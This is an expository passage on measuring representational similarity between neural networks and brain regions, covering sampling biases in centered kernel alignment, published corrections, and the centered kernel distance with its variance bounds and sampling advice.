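*Bernstein-type and Bennett-type inequalities for unbounded matrix martingales* (Kroshnin and Suvorikova, 2024) gives a bound for lengths that have no maximum, which requires only a known scale for the tails. The main term has the usual form, but the tail term has a constant of 15 and an extra logarithmic factor. At a width of 4,096 and δ = 0.01, with sub-exponential tails whose scale is five times the measured standard deviation, the tail term is larger than the main term until n reaches about 4 million.

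### Comparing two networks

Researchers often want to know whether two networks, or a network and a brain region, represent the same inputs in similar ways. Neurons in different networks do not correspond to one another, so the usual approach is to compare kernels. Subtract each neuron's average activation over the inputs, and let k̄ₐ and k̄_b be the resulting centred kernels of networks a and b. Define

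S(a, b) = E[k̄ₐ(x, x′) k̄_b(x, x′)]

for two independent inputs x and x′. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA), the cosine that Vyas and colleagues used to compare networks of different widths, is then S(a, b)/√(S(a, a) S(b, b)). It lies between 0 and 1, and rotating or rescaling the activations of either network does not change it.

The obvious estimate of S(a, b) averages over all n² pairs of sampled inputs, including the n pairs of an input with itself. The estimate of S(a, a) also averages over all pairs of recorded neurons in network a, including each neuron paired with itself. These self-pairs tend to contribute large positive products, which raise the averages. Self-paired inputs can make unrelated networks look similar because they inflate the numerator. Self-paired neurons occur only in the denominator (if the two networks share no neurons), so they make similar networks look different.

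For two tables of independent Gaussian noise with n inputs and sₐ and s_b neurons, the uncorrected score is about 1/√((1 + n/sₐ)(1 + n/s_b)). With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons in each table, it is 0.5. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested such tables with 1,024 inputs, keeping one at 1,024 neurons and increasing the other from 10 to 250,000. Over that range, the formula gives a score that rises from 0.07 to 0.71, even though the tables are unrelated. They also shuffled real brain scans so that the responses no longer matched the images. The uncorrected similarity to two image classifiers hardly changed, while a corrected score dropped to zero.

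Whether 0.5 is too high or too low for the noise tables depends on the quantity being estimated. Murphy and colleagues regard the tables as unrelated, so for them the score should be 0 and 0.5 is too high. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, use the same kind of example but hold the inputs fixed. Both tables then have the identity as their population kernel matrix, so the true CKA is 1 and the estimate is too low.

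Murphy and colleagues recommend a correction that Le Song and co-workers derived in 2012, which leaves out every term with a repeated input. Chun and colleagues point out that it does nothing about repeated neurons. With this correction, and if each neuron has the same variance over inputs, the expected score is approximately the true CKA divided by

√((1 + (γₐ − 1)/sₐ)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/s_b)).

Here γ is the participation ratio of the kernel's eigenvalues, (Σλ)²/Σλ², another measure of how many directions a representation uses. Two identical representations with γ = 300 score only 0.40 if we record 200 neurons from each, and using more inputs does not raise the score.

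Chun and colleagues leave out the repeated neurons as well. This makes the estimates of S unbiased, but a small bias remains in CKA because it is a ratio. They tested the estimator on recordings from two macaques looking at photographs, with about 1,000 electrodes per animal. They first compared two separate sets of electrodes in the same region of the same animal, where the true score should be 1. The new estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes, while the older ones fell well short. Between the two animals, the corrected similarity was about 0.6 in V1, an early visual area, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT, the last of the three.

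Correcting for the sampling of neurons as well as inputs can reverse a conclusion. Chun and colleagues also compared responses to different categories of objects within one region, where a low score suggests that the region separates the categories. V1 seemed to separate them with only the input correction, but its scores were close to 1 with both corrections, which fits its role as a set of simple filters.

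### What happens to the eigenvectors

In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) trace the loss of similarity to the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. CKA is a weighted sum of squared inner products between the eigenvectors of the two matrices, with weights proportional to the eigenvalues. When few neurons are recorded, only the leading eigenvectors keep their directions. An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue mixes with many others and points in a nearly random direction.

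This can change which of two models appears closer to a brain region. Kang and colleagues built an example with 200 inputs and 30 recorded neurons. One model closely matches the brain's first three eigenvectors, and the other matches the next three even more closely. They scored the models by canonical correlation analysis restricted to the top ten eigenvectors, which gives those ten equal weight. The second model has the higher true score but the lower measured score.

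For CKA, neuron sampling alone should not reverse such a ranking on average if we record every neuron of each model, because the numerator is unbiased and the inflated factor in the denominator is the same for all models. But it can reverse a comparison between brain regions. Suppose a model has a true CKA of 0.6 with a region where γ is 20, and 0.7 with a region where γ is 200. With 50 neurons from each region and every neuron of the model, the expected scores are about 0.51 and 0.31.

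Kang and colleagues also estimate the true similarity from the measured one. They assume that the population eigenvalues follow a power law, fit its exponent, calculate how much each eigenvector has mixed with the others, and approximately undo the mixing. On synthetic data with two identical representations, about 20 neurons were enough to recover a score near 1. The result depends on the power law being roughly right. The theory also models each recorded neuron as a random Gaussian combination of all the neurons in the population, which spreads any dominant neuron's activity across the recorded neurons. A real recorded subset can miss the dominant neuron altogether, so the theory is too optimistic for layers with massive activations.

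### A distance with an unbiased estimator

Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased in general. Their example uses inputs u drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Every neuron in network a computes √2 cos(2πu), while each neuron in network b computes the same function with probability p and √2 cos(4πu) otherwise. The true CKA is p/√(2p² − 2p + 1). With s recorded neurons, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in p of degree at most s, so it cannot equal this expression over a whole range of p.

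They therefore study the *centered kernel distance* (CKD), which omits the ratio:

CKD² = S(a, a) + S(b, b) − 2S(a, b).

This is the mean squared difference between the two centred kernels. In the example it equals 2(1 − p)², a polynomial of degree two, so two neurons from network b are enough for an unbiased estimate. In general, the estimator averages a function of four different inputs and two different neurons from each network over all possible choices, so no input or neuron is paired with itself. An efficient formula computes this average without enumerating the choices. The estimate can be negative when the two networks are very similar.

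Suppose we sample n inputs, and sₐ and s_b neurons, all independently. Write ε = 1/n + 1/sₐ + 1/s_b. The main theorem bounds the variance of the estimated CKD² by

c · max(q, q²) · (CKD² ε + ε²),

where c is an absolute constant. The quantity q is a fourth moment. For each input, take the fourth power of a neuron's deviation from its own average activation, average it over neurons, and let q be the largest value for any input and either network.

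The proof counts overlaps. The variance of the estimator is the average covariance between two random choices of inputs and neurons. If the choices have nothing in common, the covariance is zero. They share exactly one neuron of a given network with probability at most 4/s, and exactly one input with probability at most 16/n. In both cases the covariance is at most q·CKD², because fixing a single neuron or input has no effect on the expected value when the two kernels agree. The probability of two or more shared elements is at most 256ε², and the covariance is then at most 256q². Adding these contributions gives

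variance ≤ 16q·CKD² ε + 65,536 q² ε².

The CKD bound does not depend on the number of input dimensions, because CKD averages over pairs of inputs. The uniform bounds for a whole sphere did, because they had to cover the worst pair. The CKD bound also adapts to the networks, since the standard deviation of the estimate shrinks like √ε for clearly different networks and like ε for identical ones.

### A rate without a confidence interval

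A bound with an unspecified c is good for comparing experiments, since c cancels. For example, with a budget of one million activations per network, ε is 0.0201 for 10,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each network. For 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, it is 0.003, almost seven times smaller. However, a confidence interval around a measured distance requires a numerical value for the variance. Changing c from 1 to 65,536 changes the guaranteed standard deviation by a factor of 256.

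The proof gives a value for c, but it is too large to be useful at ordinary sample sizes. For sign neurons that are each positive on half of the inputs, q is 1 and CKD² is at most 2. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 such neurons from each network, the second term of the bound is 0.59. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error bound at one percent failure probability is at least 7.7, which is vacuous. Even for two identical networks, reducing the bound to 0.2 would take about 38,000 inputs and as many neurons from each network. Xiong and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant and expect the best one to be much smaller.

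Their bound on q can also be loose. They show that q is at most 384 for ReLU neurons with standard Gaussian weights and unit-length inputs, but a direct calculation gives about 0.63 in high dimensions. Using this value shrinks the second term of the variance bound by a factor of about 370,000.

### Tests and advice on sampling

Xiong and colleagues tested the rate in three settings, starting with random ReLU layers with 10, 100 and 1,000 input dimensions. More dimensions did not make the estimates worse. With many inputs and neurons, the variance relative to the true distance was lower in high dimensions, where the two layers they compared were closer together. At 1,000 dimensions, the variance fell more like 1/(ns) than 1/n + 1/s over most of the range, which is faster than the bound requires.

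The second setting used convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs. The variance followed the predicted pattern both on ImageNet images and on pictures of objects against a white background, which were absent from the training data. The third setting used recordings from two macaques, with about 200 to 500 recording sites in each of V1, V4 and IT and 22,248 images shown once each. The pattern held within regions, across regions and between the animals and the artificial networks. In both the trained networks and the recordings, adding only inputs or only neurons eventually stopped reducing the variance.

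They therefore mainly advise sampling about as many neurons as inputs. This is a rule of thumb, since the best ratio depends on constants that the rate leaves out and on how hard it is to obtain each additional neuron or image. When they compared four networks and six sets of recordings at once, 100 images with 100 neurons captured their similarities more accurately than many more images with fewer neurons. With small samples, CKD also ranked these similarities more accurately than CKA did, possibly because CKA has to estimate the scale of each representation before dividing by it. However, CKD depends on scale, so multiplying one network's activations by a constant changes the distance.

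To get a confidence interval, Xiong and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which resamples the recorded inputs and neurons together many times to see how much the estimate varies. The interval is approximate, with no finite-sample guarantee, and is unreliable when the distance is near zero. To test whether two representations are the same, they suggest a permutation test instead.

Response noise, whether from a brain or a network with dropout, does not bias the estimator if the noise is independent across neurons. If neurons share noise, presenting each input twice is enough to remove the bias, provided the estimator multiplies responses of different neurons only when they come from different presentations.

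We can usually record the whole layer of an artificial network, so the choice of estimator depends on what we want to measure. To measure the distance between the two recorded networks, we keep each neuron's product with itself and correct only for repeated inputs. If we also leave out those products, we estimate the distance between two larger populations from which the recorded neurons were independently sampled. The difference can be large. For a layer of 1,000 uncorrelated sign neurons, S(a, a) is 0.001, all of which comes from neurons paired with themselves. A trained layer may have no corresponding larger population, because its neurons were never drawn independently.
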